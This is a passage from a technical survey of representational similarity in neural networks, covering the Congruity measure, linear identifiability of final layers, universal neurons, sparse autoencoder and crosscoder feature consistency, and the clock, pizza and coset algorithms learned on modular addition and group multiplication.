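The scores between different algorithms are more informative. They averaged 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups and 0.43 within the sorting group. Sun and Toneva suggest that Congruity could therefore measure the degree of broad differences between algorithms. The sorting algorithms share an intermediate result, the sorted list, which would make their representations more alike. But 0.43 is the average of a four-by-four block of scores. If the block includes each algorithm's comparison with itself, and those four scores are near 1, the average between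 different sorting algorithms is only about 0.24.

### GPT-2 and Pythia on indirect object identification

The second experiment compared GPT-2 and Pythia models, from 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, on the task with Mary and John. Sun and Toneva relied on earlier circuit studies to decide which models should match. Merullo and colleagues had found the same circuit in GPT-2 Small and Medium, and Tigges, Hanna and colleagues had found a consistent circuit across Pythia sizes (*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, 2024).

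Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside the circuit with those from a sentence in which the two names were swapped. They then compared representations on 200 sentences. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Sun and Toneva conclude that Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-160M are interpretively equivalent on this task, so interpreting the smaller one would be enough.

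The model families separate clearly, but this may not be because they use different algorithms. Tigges and colleagues describe the Pythia circuits as similar to those known from other models, and both GPT-2 and Pythia use name-mover heads to copy the answer. They report a difference in copy suppression heads, which lower the score of names that have already appeared. These heads lower the score of the correct name in GPT-2 and of the wrong name in Pythia. The two families also differ in their training data and in how they encode word order, and either could make their representations differ even if the algorithm were the same.

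Some scores also do not fit the grouping. Pythia-160M was unusually congruent with GPT-2 Medium, and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 Small. Sun and Toneva do not know why, but suggest that the name-mover heads in each pair of models may have similar representations.

The high scores within families are also ambiguous because Sun and Toneva report only the combined score. Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-160M differ greatly in size, so altering unused heads may spread their variants by very different amounts. One comparison could then succeed almost every time while the other failed, and the combined score would still be near 1.

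The language-model variants are another limitation. Each was the original network with some head outputs replaced, whereas the variants in the permutation task had different weights and architectures. Replacing head outputs could not turn GPT-2 Small into a copy trained from another seed, even if that copy used the same algorithm. Two models could therefore share an algorithm and still get a low score because their sampled variants are never close to each other. Testing several seeds of one architecture would show how often this happens.

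Sun and Toneva's own analysis of sampling shows how much coverage matters. To estimate interpretive compression, they divide the set of implementations into $C$ small regions and require enough samples to hit every one. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, it is enough to draw

$$m \ge \frac{\ln C-\ln\alpha}{p_{\min}}$$

variants, where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of hitting the least likely region. For 1,000 equally likely regions and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is about 9,900 variants. If the available alterations can never reach some region, $p_{\min}$ is 0 and no number of samples is enough.

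### Next-token prediction and parts of speech

The last experiment compared two tasks within GPT-2. One was predicting the next token in 100 sentences from web pages. The other was naming a new word's part of speech after examples such as "tree:noun" and "run:verb". Sun and Toneva expected the two tasks to be most alike when the next token depends mainly on grammar.

Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens, and the scores for articles and prepositions did not differ significantly from this. Full stops, question marks and exclamation marks scored significantly higher, as did closing brackets and quotation marks, with medium-sized effects. The effects were small for opening brackets and quotation marks, and for punctuation in general.

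This pattern fits the prediction, but it is weak evidence of a shared algorithm. The theorems assume two models with nearly the same outputs on one shared task, which does not hold here. The baseline of 0.48 is also high, exceeding the average among the four sorting algorithms. Closing brackets are a particular problem because a transformer with one attention layer can predict them with a simple rule that looks for an earlier opening bracket, as Sun and Toneva mention. That rule does not require identifying any part of speech, so a higher score for these tokens may reflect similar representations without a common algorithm.

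## Representations and features shared between models

Congruity uses linear maps to measure whether two models' representations are close, a choice Sun and Toneva could justify only with a hypothesis. For the last layer of language models, there is a proof that if two models give exactly the same next-token probabilities, then under mild conditions a single linear map converts one model's final-layer vectors into the other's. Whether earlier layers correspond is an empirical question, and the answer depends on whether researchers compare single neurons, learned features or whole spaces of activations.

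### What equal probabilities guarantee

A language model turns a text $x$ into a final vector $f(x)$ of $M$ numbers and takes its inner product with a vector $g(y)$ for every possible next token $y$. Softmax converts these scores into probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(f(x)^{\top}g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)^{\top}g(y')\big)}.$$

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) shows that many classifiers and language models, including BERT and GPT-2, have this form. Suppose a second model with vectors $f'$ and $g'$ gives the same probabilities. The proof has four steps.

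1. Divide the probability of a token $y$ by that of a fixed token $y_0$. The sum in the denominator cancels, and the logarithm of the ratio is $(g(y)-g(y_0))^{\top}f(x)$.
2. The second model has the same ratios, so $(g(y)-g(y_0))^{\top}f(x) = (g'(y)-g'(y_0))^{\top}f'(x)$ for every token.
3. Choose $M$ tokens and make their difference vectors the columns of two square matrices, $L$ for the first model and $L'$ for the second. Then $L^{\top}f(x) = L'^{\top}f'(x)$.
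4. If both matrices are invertible, $f'(x) = Af(x)$ with $A = (L'^{\top})^{-1}L^{\top}$.

$A$ contains only token vectors, so it is the same for every text. The condition in step 4, known as diversity, requires at least $M+1$ tokens whose vectors do not all lie in a smaller subspace. GPT-2 Small has about 50,000 tokens and $M = 768$, so it has far more than the required number of tokens.

For example, let $M = 2$ and let the first model's vectors for three tokens be (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). For a text with $f(x) = (2, 1)$, the three tokens get the scores 0, 2 and 1. If the second model's token vectors are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), the only vector that produces the same scores is $f'(x) = (1, 1)$. In general, $f' = (f_1-f_2,\ f_2)$, so $f'$ is a linear function of $f$.

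Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, extend the result to models that add a bias to each token's score. The biases can compensate for a constant shift in every final vector, so the map is affine (linear plus a constant shift). They state the theorem for a finite set of inputs, so exact agreement on a chosen set of texts is enough for a linear relation on that set, provided that the vectors of those texts span the space.

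### Models of different widths

The matrices in step 4 are square, so the proof applies only to models of the same width. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removes this restriction and the diversity condition by ignoring the parts of a vector that cannot affect the output. Suppose a model's final vectors have three coordinates, but its token vectors all have 0 in the third. The third coordinate of the final vectors could then be any function of the text, such as the square of the first coordinate, without changing any probability. A linear map from a two-dimensional model with the same outputs could not predict that square.

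Marconato and colleagues project the final vectors of both models onto the directions that affect the output, and prove that an invertible linear map relates the projected vectors. Both models must have the same number of these directions, even if the models differ in width.

"All or None: Identifiable Linear Properties of Next-Token Predictors in Language Modeling" examines why linear patterns are so common in language models. For example, the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is often parallel to the one from "lucky" to "luckiest". The paper proves that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same next-token probabilities or in none of them. One such property is that a flat boundary separates texts according to whether the model would answer "yes" to "Is the text written in English?". The result does not cover properties that involve directions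 with no effect on the model's output. Final vectors that form a parallelogram in one model can therefore form a different shape in another model with identical outputs.

The guarantee covers only the last layer because the scores depend linearly only on that layer's representation. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences by applying CCA to the main principal components of each layer. The last layers were much more strongly correlated across models than the three earlier layers they tested. This fits the theory only loosely, since the four models do not have equal outputs. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes the identifiability of intermediate layers as an open problem.

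### Nearly equal probabilities

Separately trained models never agree exactly, so the theorem's practical value depends on what happens when they nearly agree. Using a construction that rearranges the classes, Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can output almost the same probabilities while no linear map comes close to relating their final layers.

For example, two image classifiers might each have four classes and two-dimensional final vectors. Each image's vector has length 1 and points in the same direction as its class vector $g(y)$, which has length 10. The second model swaps the first model's directions for dogs and ships.

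| Class | Direction, first model | Direction, second model | Probability for a cat image, first model | Probability for a cat image, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Dog | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 |
| Ship | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.000000002 | 0.00005 |
| Truck | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

Cats and ships have opposite vectors in the first model but perpendicular ones in the second. A linear map sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors, so no linear map can turn the first model's vectors into the second's. Yet both models assign the correct class a probability close to 1 for every image.

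The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, is only about 0.0005 here, even though the two models' log-probabilities for "dog" differ by 10. KL divergence weights each difference in log-probability by the probability of the class, so unlikely classes contribute little. The linear map in the theorem is derived from the log-probabilities of all classes, without this weighting.

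Longer class vectors make the contrast more extreme. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, increasing the vectors' length from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the two models never rose above 0.001. The same effect may occur in language models, since often only a few next tokens are plausible.

They also found swapped classes in image classifiers with two-dimensional final layers, trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. In one model, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The two models had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but an average canonical correlation of only 0.55. This result is weaker than the theorem, because the divergence between the models was about 1.1, so their probabilities were not nearly equal. Two dimensions also leave little room for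 every pair of similar classes among the ten to be neighbours.

A stricter kind of agreement does guarantee similar representations. Lee and Kondor compare the raw scores before softmax. If the two models' score vectors differ by at most $\varepsilon^2$ in mean squared distance, some linear map predicts the second model's final vectors from the first's with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon^2/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of the second model's matrix of token vectors. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance based on log-probabilities, in which unlikely classes also count. They prove that if this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the models' $M$-dimensional representations differ by at most $2M\varepsilon$. Their dissimilarity measure cannot exceed 1, so for $M = 768$ the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.00065. Even their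 CIFAR-10 models with two-dimensional representations were not close enough for the bound to be informative.

### Neurons that recur across seeds

The theorems allow any invertible linear map, so they leave open whether two models share individual neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested this on five GPT-2 Small and five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different seeds. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and recorded how strongly each neuron in one model correlated with its best match in each of the others. They averaged these correlations for each neuron, then subtracted the best correlation it reached after a random rotation of the other model's layers. The difference measures how much the match depends on the neurons themselves rather than only on the space they span.

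Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium (about 1.3%) passed a threshold of 0.5, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 Small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principled threshold exists. The neurons that passed were consistent across copies. A neuron's best match in the most similar copy had a correlation only about 0.1 higher than its best match in the least similar one.

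These universal neurons usually had clear interpretations. Some responded to a particular letter, to a comma in the previous token or to medical text, and others to a token's position. They were inactive on most inputs and strongly active on a few, and they had large weights despite weight decay, which suggests the model depends on them. Matching neurons in different models tended to lie at similar depths. Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons with recurring effects on the output, such as lowering the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years.

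The low percentages of matching neurons are not good evidence against universality. Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. Two models could represent the same concepts but distribute them differently over their neurons, and a search for one-to-one matches between neurons would miss the shared concepts.

### Retraining a sparse autoencoder

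Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to solve the problem of polysemantic neurons. An SAE is a small network that rewrites a model's activations $a$ as a sum of a few learned directions:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the sum. There are many more latents than neurons, but almost all of them are zero on any one input, either because training penalizes active latents (as in ReLU SAEs) or because the SAE keeps only the $k$ largest (as in TopK SAEs). Researchers label each latent by looking at the texts that activate it.

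If SAEs recovered the features a model uses, two SAEs trained on the same model should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Reordering the latents is a weight symmetry of an SAE, so they first paired the latents one to one by solving an assignment problem, as Git Re-Basin does for neurons. They did this once with encoder weights and once with decoder weights, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

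Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order but different random seeds, shared 42% of their roughly 33,000 latents. For Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30%. Training SAEs from more seeds only slowly reduced the share of latents without a match. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight.

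Latents found in more SAEs had better explanations on average, but some that appeared in only one SAE were also easy to explain. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other SAE responded to single characters inside longer words. A researcher who trains only one SAE will therefore miss some interpretable features that would have appeared with another seed.

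Larger dictionaries and more active latents lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it. ReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 reported overlaps above 90%. Paulo and Belrose attribute the instability to the training objective, which has many local optima.

These comparisons all involve two descriptions of the same network, so the disagreement between them doesn't come from the network itself. If a study trains a separate SAE on each of two models and finds that 30% of their features match, that result doesn't show that the models differ. High overlap can also be misleading. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. Another group had found that features matched well between neighbouring layers in that collection, and the shared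 seed may partly explain this.

### Why the features are not canonical

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into simpler ones). This requires more than a canonical form, which only has to be a fixed choice among equivalent descriptions. The experiments with different seeds are evidence against uniqueness, and Leask and colleagues tested completeness and atomicity.

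"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether SAEs are complete by comparing SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 Small. Its procedure, called stitching, adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the error in the reconstructed activations. A fall in error means the latent supplied information that the smaller SAE lacked, while a rise means the smaller SAE already represented that information, which is now counted twice. Many latents lowered the error, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete, and many others raised it. Latents with a cosine similarity below about 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE tended to lower it.

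Larger SAEs tend to merge features, so using the largest possible SAE does not solve the problem. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. With nine latents, it can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training for sparsity favours the nine combinations, although the six simpler features explain the same data.

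Leask and colleagues tested whether SAE latents can be broken down further by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. A latent for Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. The parts resembled latents in smaller SAEs, which suggests that large SAEs often combine what smaller ones represent separately. They recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task, and are unsure whether canonical units exist.

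### Attempts to make features more consistent

Some methods change how SAEs are trained so that their features agree more closely. Marks and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs together and forced their features to align. The Archetypal SAE, which Fel, Lubana and colleagues proposed in 2025 for vision models, allows only feature directions that are weighted averages of real activations. Both methods restrict the solutions that training can reach. As with restrictions on alignment maps, the resulting agreement comes partly from the restriction, so it doesn't prove that the network uses these features.

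Training on more data can also make SAE features more reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens of activations with a reference trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that strictly matched the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million. The quality of automatically generated feature descriptions did not improve consistently with more data, and in several settings it was higher for SAEs trained on less. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well and have readable features with much less data than it needs to learn reproducible ones.

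Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features learned from part of the data converge to those learned from all of it as the amount of data grows. The theorem assumes that training finds the best solution, which the results across seeds give reason to doubt. It also assumes that this solution is unique up to reordering, which is close to what researchers want to establish.

Another response is to compare the subspaces that features span instead of matching features one by one. Two sets of four perpendicular directions can span the same space even if every cosine between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.5 or −0.5, in which case no feature would pass a matching threshold of 0.7. Ghosh and colleagues cite Lan and colleagues, who found that the spaces spanned by SAE features are similar even across language models. They also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found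 that the features that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction and lie in low-dimensional subspaces that recur across seeds. On this view, much of the instability is a free choice of axes within a stable subspace, like the choice of basis inside an attention head, and the subspace would be a better candidate for an invariant than the individual feature.

### Crosscoders

Matching two dictionaries after training adds its own errors, and crosscoders avoid this step by learning a single dictionary for both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced them in 2024 for comparing models and for tracking features across layers. For two models, the crosscoder receives their activations $a_1$ and $a_2$ on the same token and computes one set of latents, from which it reconstructs both:

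$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(E_1a_1 + E_2a_2 + b), \qquad \hat a_1 = D_1z + c_1, \qquad \hat a_2 = D_2z + c_2.$$

Each latent has one direction in each model, given by column $d_1$ of $D_1$ and column $d_2$ of $D_2$. A latent counts as shared if both directions are long, and as specific to one model if its direction in the other is close to zero. The activity pattern of a shared latent over the inputs helps to reconstruct the activations of both models. Its two directions can be completely different, and the models can have different widths, because $d_1$ and $d_2$ are not compared entry by entry.

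Sharing a crosscoder latent is a weaker relation than sharing a mechanism. The encoder sums contributions from both models' activations, so it can detect a pattern mainly in the first model and use it to reconstruct the second, as long as the second model's activations vary with that pattern. A single latent can also combine two concepts that always occur together in the data, even if each model represents only one of them.

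Latents that look specific to one model are also ambiguous. The original sparsity penalty sums $z_i(\lVert d_1\rVert + \lVert d_2\rVert)$ over the latents, so a shared latent with activity 2 and two directions of length 1 adds 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. Replacing it with two latents that are active on the same inputs, one for each model, adds 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4. The reconstruction and the penalty are unchanged, so the shared latent is better only because it uses fewer of the limited number of latents. A researcher who finds a latent that seems specific to one model should therefore check whether another latent represents the same feature in the other model. They should also train the crosscoder from several seeds, since it learns its dictionary in much the same way as an SAE.

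### The convergence hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that as models grow and improve, their representations become more alike, even across architectures and between images and text, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) formalises this idea by modelling all images and texts as generated from a single hidden space, with a separate generating function for each kind of data. Learning a representation then means recovering a point in the hidden space from the data it generated, up to some transformation.

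The strength of the claim that models share representations depends on which transformations it allows. If it allows only rotation, shifting and rescaling, it implies that all good models have the same geometry. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) researchers usually assume instead that the hidden space is sparse, which would require models to share features. If any reversible transformation is allowed, the claim is nearly trivial, for the same reason that claims based on unrestricted alignment maps are.

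A later paper, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), reports that better models look more similar only when researchers measure the overlap between nearest neighbours, and that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. Neighbour overlap is a local measure. If we bend a straight row of points into a horseshoe, every point keeps its nearest neighbours, but no linear map turns the row into the horseshoe.

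The width effect that Gröger and colleagues found in CKA cannot explain this trend, because the chance level of neighbour overlap does not depend on width. Depth might explain part of it, since larger models have more layers and so more pairs of layers from which to pick the best score.

Small experiments provide some evidence of convergence under linear measures. Roeder and colleagues trained pairs of networks to predict which patches of an image belong together. CCA similarity between the two networks in a pair rose with the amount of data, the length of training and the number of hidden units, which ranged from 64 to 8,192. The layer they compared always had 64 outputs, so comparing wider layers does not explain the increase with network size. Nielsen and colleagues similarly found that wider networks had more similar representations on a simple two-dimensional classification task. But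 in both experiments all the networks had the same design and training data, and the hypothesis also covers models whose designs and training data differ.

Lee and Kondor tested this across model families. They trained linear probes on Qwen 2.5 7B to detect properties such as toxicity. They then ran unlabelled texts through Qwen and a second model, and used the paired activations to fit a linear map between the directions the probes read in Qwen and the second model's activations. This let them apply the probes to the second model without labelled examples from it. The table shows the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

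| Property | Qwen 7B (original) | Qwen 3B | Mistral 7B | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Harmful content | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Sentiment | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Moderation | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.51 |

The low scores for random weights show that the fitted map alone could not produce most of these results. Qwen and Mistral must therefore both represent these properties in a form that a linear map can translate. This is only partial evidence for convergence, because two models can compute the sentiment of a text differently and still represent it in a similar way. How much the models share also varies by property. The sentiment probe transferred to Mistral with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas the jailbreaking probe lost most of its accuracy. A single similarity score for the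 whole layer would have hidden this difference.

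## Modular addition and group multiplication as test cases

To compare computations and not just representations, researchers need networks they can understand completely. They have studied small networks trained on modular addition more thoroughly than any others. Addition modulo 113 has only 12,769 pairs of inputs, so a researcher can test an explanation on all of them. Mathematicians understand the task well, and several algorithms solve it correctly. Researchers still disagree about whether the networks trained on it learn the same algorithm.

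### The clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the possible input pairs. Later papers call its algorithm the clock, because it places numbers on a circle and adds their angles. For a modulus $p$ and an integer frequency $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/p$.

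1. The embedding matrix, which turns each input number into a vector, places $a$ at the point $(\cos w_ka, \sin w_ka)$ on a circle and does the same for $b$.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these coordinates to add the two angles:
$$\cos w_k(a+b) = \cos w_ka\cos w_kb - \sin w_ka\sin w_kb,$$
$$\sin w_k(a+b) = \sin w_ka\cos w_kb + \cos w_ka\sin w_kb.$$
3. The output weights give every candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum. This step is linear, because it only multiplies the cosine and sine from step 2 by fixed weights, $\cos w_kc$ and $\sin w_kc$, and adds the two products.
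4. The network adds up the scores from several frequencies.

For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. At frequency 1, each number is 51.4 degrees further round the circle than the one before it, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. These angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 102.9, the angle of 2. The same method works at frequencies 2 and 3, where the steps are two and three times as large.

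| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

Each frequency gives 2 the highest score, but its lead over the runner-up is only 0.38. Since the frequencies have different runners-up, adding their scores increases the lead to 3.5. Adding frequencies matters more for a larger modulus. Modulo 113, a single frequency gives the correct answer a lead of only about 0.0015.

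The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A weighted sum of the five score formulas explained 95% of the variance in its outputs. Removing any one of these frequencies from the outputs made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%.

Because they knew the final frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could also look for the circuit at earlier checkpoints. They measured the loss with only these frequencies kept, and the training loss with them removed. The circuit formed gradually between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while performance on unseen sums was still poor. Accuracy jumped only afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. Tensor similarity, described earlier, tracks grokking from the weights without knowing the frequencies. Barez and colleagues cite a later explanation of grokking by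 Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete and weight decay favours the more efficient one.

### The pizza algorithm

The clock has to multiply a number that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$. Attention can do this because its weights depend on the tokens and multiply the values that a head moves. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and found that a network with constant attention used a different procedure, which they called the pizza.

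1. The embedding places $a$ and $b$ on a circle, as in the clock.
2. The network averages the two points. Their midpoint is
$$\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right).$$
3. The MLP doubles the midpoint's angle using absolute values instead of products. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, because $|z| = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$, and $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is approximately $\cos 2t$.
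4. The score for each candidate is then approximately
$$\left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w_k(a+b-c).$$

The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle. The lines for different sums divide the disc into slices, hence the name. The table shows four pairs whose sum is 2 modulo 7, at frequency 1.

| Pair | Angle of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
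|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 51.4° | 1.00 |
| 0 + 2 | 51.4° | 0.62 |
| 4 + 5 | 231.4° | 0.90 |
| 3 + 6 | 231.4° | 0.22 |

Doubling either 51.4 or 231.4 degrees gives the point for 2 on the circle, so the answer is right for all four pairs. But the distance from the centre multiplies all the scores, so they are less than a quarter as large for 3 + 6 as for 1 + 1. When the two numbers in a pair are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, they almost cancel, and a little noise can change the answer. Other frequencies can compensate. At frequency 2, for example, the factor for 3 + 6 is 0.90.

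### Telling a clock from a pizza

The Clock and Pizza algorithms can both compute every sum correctly, so accuracy does not distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues therefore designed two measures based on the differences between the algorithms' formulas.

Gradient symmetricity compares how an output score responds to small changes in the embeddings of $a$ and $b$. A pizza uses only the average of the two embeddings, so the responses are the same. In a clock, the response to each embedding depends on the other embedding, so the two responses generally differ. The measure was 99.4% for the example pizza and 33.4% for the example clock.

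Distance irrelevance measures whether the score of the correct answer depends on $a-b$. It is the average spread of this score among inputs with the same difference, divided by its spread over all inputs. A perfect pizza with one frequency would have a distance irrelevance of 0, because the difference determines the score. The values for the two example networks were 0.17 and 0.85.

Zhong and colleagues also reduced the embeddings to a single circle and compared the outputs with both formulas. For the network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the outputs, and the clock formula explained 75%. This network was 32.8% accurate with one circle and 91.4% accurate with three. To reach 100%, it needed three more circles, which work best on the pairs that the first three handle badly. The clock network was fully accurate with three circles.

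To find out what decides between the two algorithms, they varied a setting they call the attention rate, $\alpha$. It replaces a head's attention pattern $M$ by

$$\alpha M + (1-\alpha)J,$$

where $J$ is a table of ones. At $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary attention, and at $\alpha = 0$ it is constant. In one-layer transformers, low rates led to pizzas and high rates to clocks, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Networks near the boundary may combine the two, using some circles as clocks and others as pizzas. The boundary moved to higher attention rates in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention.

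Not every network is a clock or a pizza, however. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Some of the others had embeddings along a line or on a looping curve, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work. The test may exclude some ordinary clocks and pizzas, because it examines the principal components of the embeddings one at a time. If two circles have nearly equal variance, their principal components can mix, for the same reason that nearly tied singular values make a canonical form unstable. This mixing could produce looping curves in a network that computes with clean circles, but it is less likely to explain the lines.

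### Representations of groups

A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Addition modulo $p$ is one example. Another is $S_5$, the 120 ways of reordering five objects, where combining two elements means doing one reordering after the other. Unlike in addition, the result can depend on which element comes first.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed a generalisation of the clock to all finite groups. It uses representations in the mathematical sense, which differs from a network's internal representations. A mathematical representation assigns a matrix $\rho(x)$ to every group element $x$ so that $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. All representations can be built from irreducible ones. For modular addition, the irreducible representations are mostly 2 × 2 rotation matrices, one set for each frequency. $S_5$ has six irreducible representations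 besides the trivial one. The simplest is the sign, which is 1 for a reordering made of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices.

The proposed algorithm converts $a$ and $b$ to matrices, multiplies them, and scores each candidate $c$ by the trace of $\rho(abc^{-1})$. In the standard representation, the trace of a reordering is one less than the number of objects it leaves in place. The trace is 4 when $c = ab$, because $abc^{-1}$ then leaves every object in place, and at most 2 otherwise. For modular addition, the trace is $2\cos w_k(a+b-c)$, which is twice the clock's score.

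Chughtai and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds each, and 50 more MLPs on $S_5$. In the $S_5$ network they examined most closely, the traces of the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the outputs. Removing the standard representation's $\rho(ab)$ from the neurons raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

Chughtai and colleagues concluded that every network used this algorithm, but not with the same representations. Most of the 50 networks used two representations, typically the sign and the standard, but some used different ones or more than two. Transformers used fewer than MLPs. The researchers take this as evidence against strong universality, the claim that all networks trained in similar ways have the same features and circuits. They take it as evidence for weak universality, which requires only common principles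 that each network may apply with its own somewhat arbitrary choice of features. They compare the known list from which these features come to a periodic table.

### The coset account

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks of the same design on $S_5$ and 100 on $S_6$, and came to a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except for the sign, and they describe neurons that respond to cosets. For example, the reorderings that leave object 1 in place form a smaller group within $S_5$, called a subgroup. Its cosets divide all 120 reorderings into five sets of 24, according to where they put object 1.

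A neuron can help to test whether doing $b$ and then $a$ moves an object from place 1 to place 5. In this example, the five places have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron computes the value of the place from which $a$ fills place 5, minus the value of the place where $b$ puts the object from place 1. If $b$ puts that object in place 3 and $a$ fills place 5 from place 3, the difference is 0 and the object ends up in place 5. If $a$ instead fills place 5 from place 2, the difference is 2 and the object ends up elsewhere. ReLU removes negative differences, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Whenever either neuron is active, the network gives higher scores to answers that do not move the object from place 1 to place 5. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of starting and ending places, and together they identify the reordering.

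More than 99% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than over the whole group, and most were nearly constant on each coset. Removing the neurons without this structure left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks. Stander and colleagues then tested their account with interventions.

| Change to the $S_5$ networks | Mean accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 0.000002 |
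| Exchange the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the sign of the contribution from $a$ | 0% | 22.39 |
| Reverse the signs of both contributions | 100% | 0.000002 |
| Replace ReLU by the absolute value | 100% | 0.0000000000004 |

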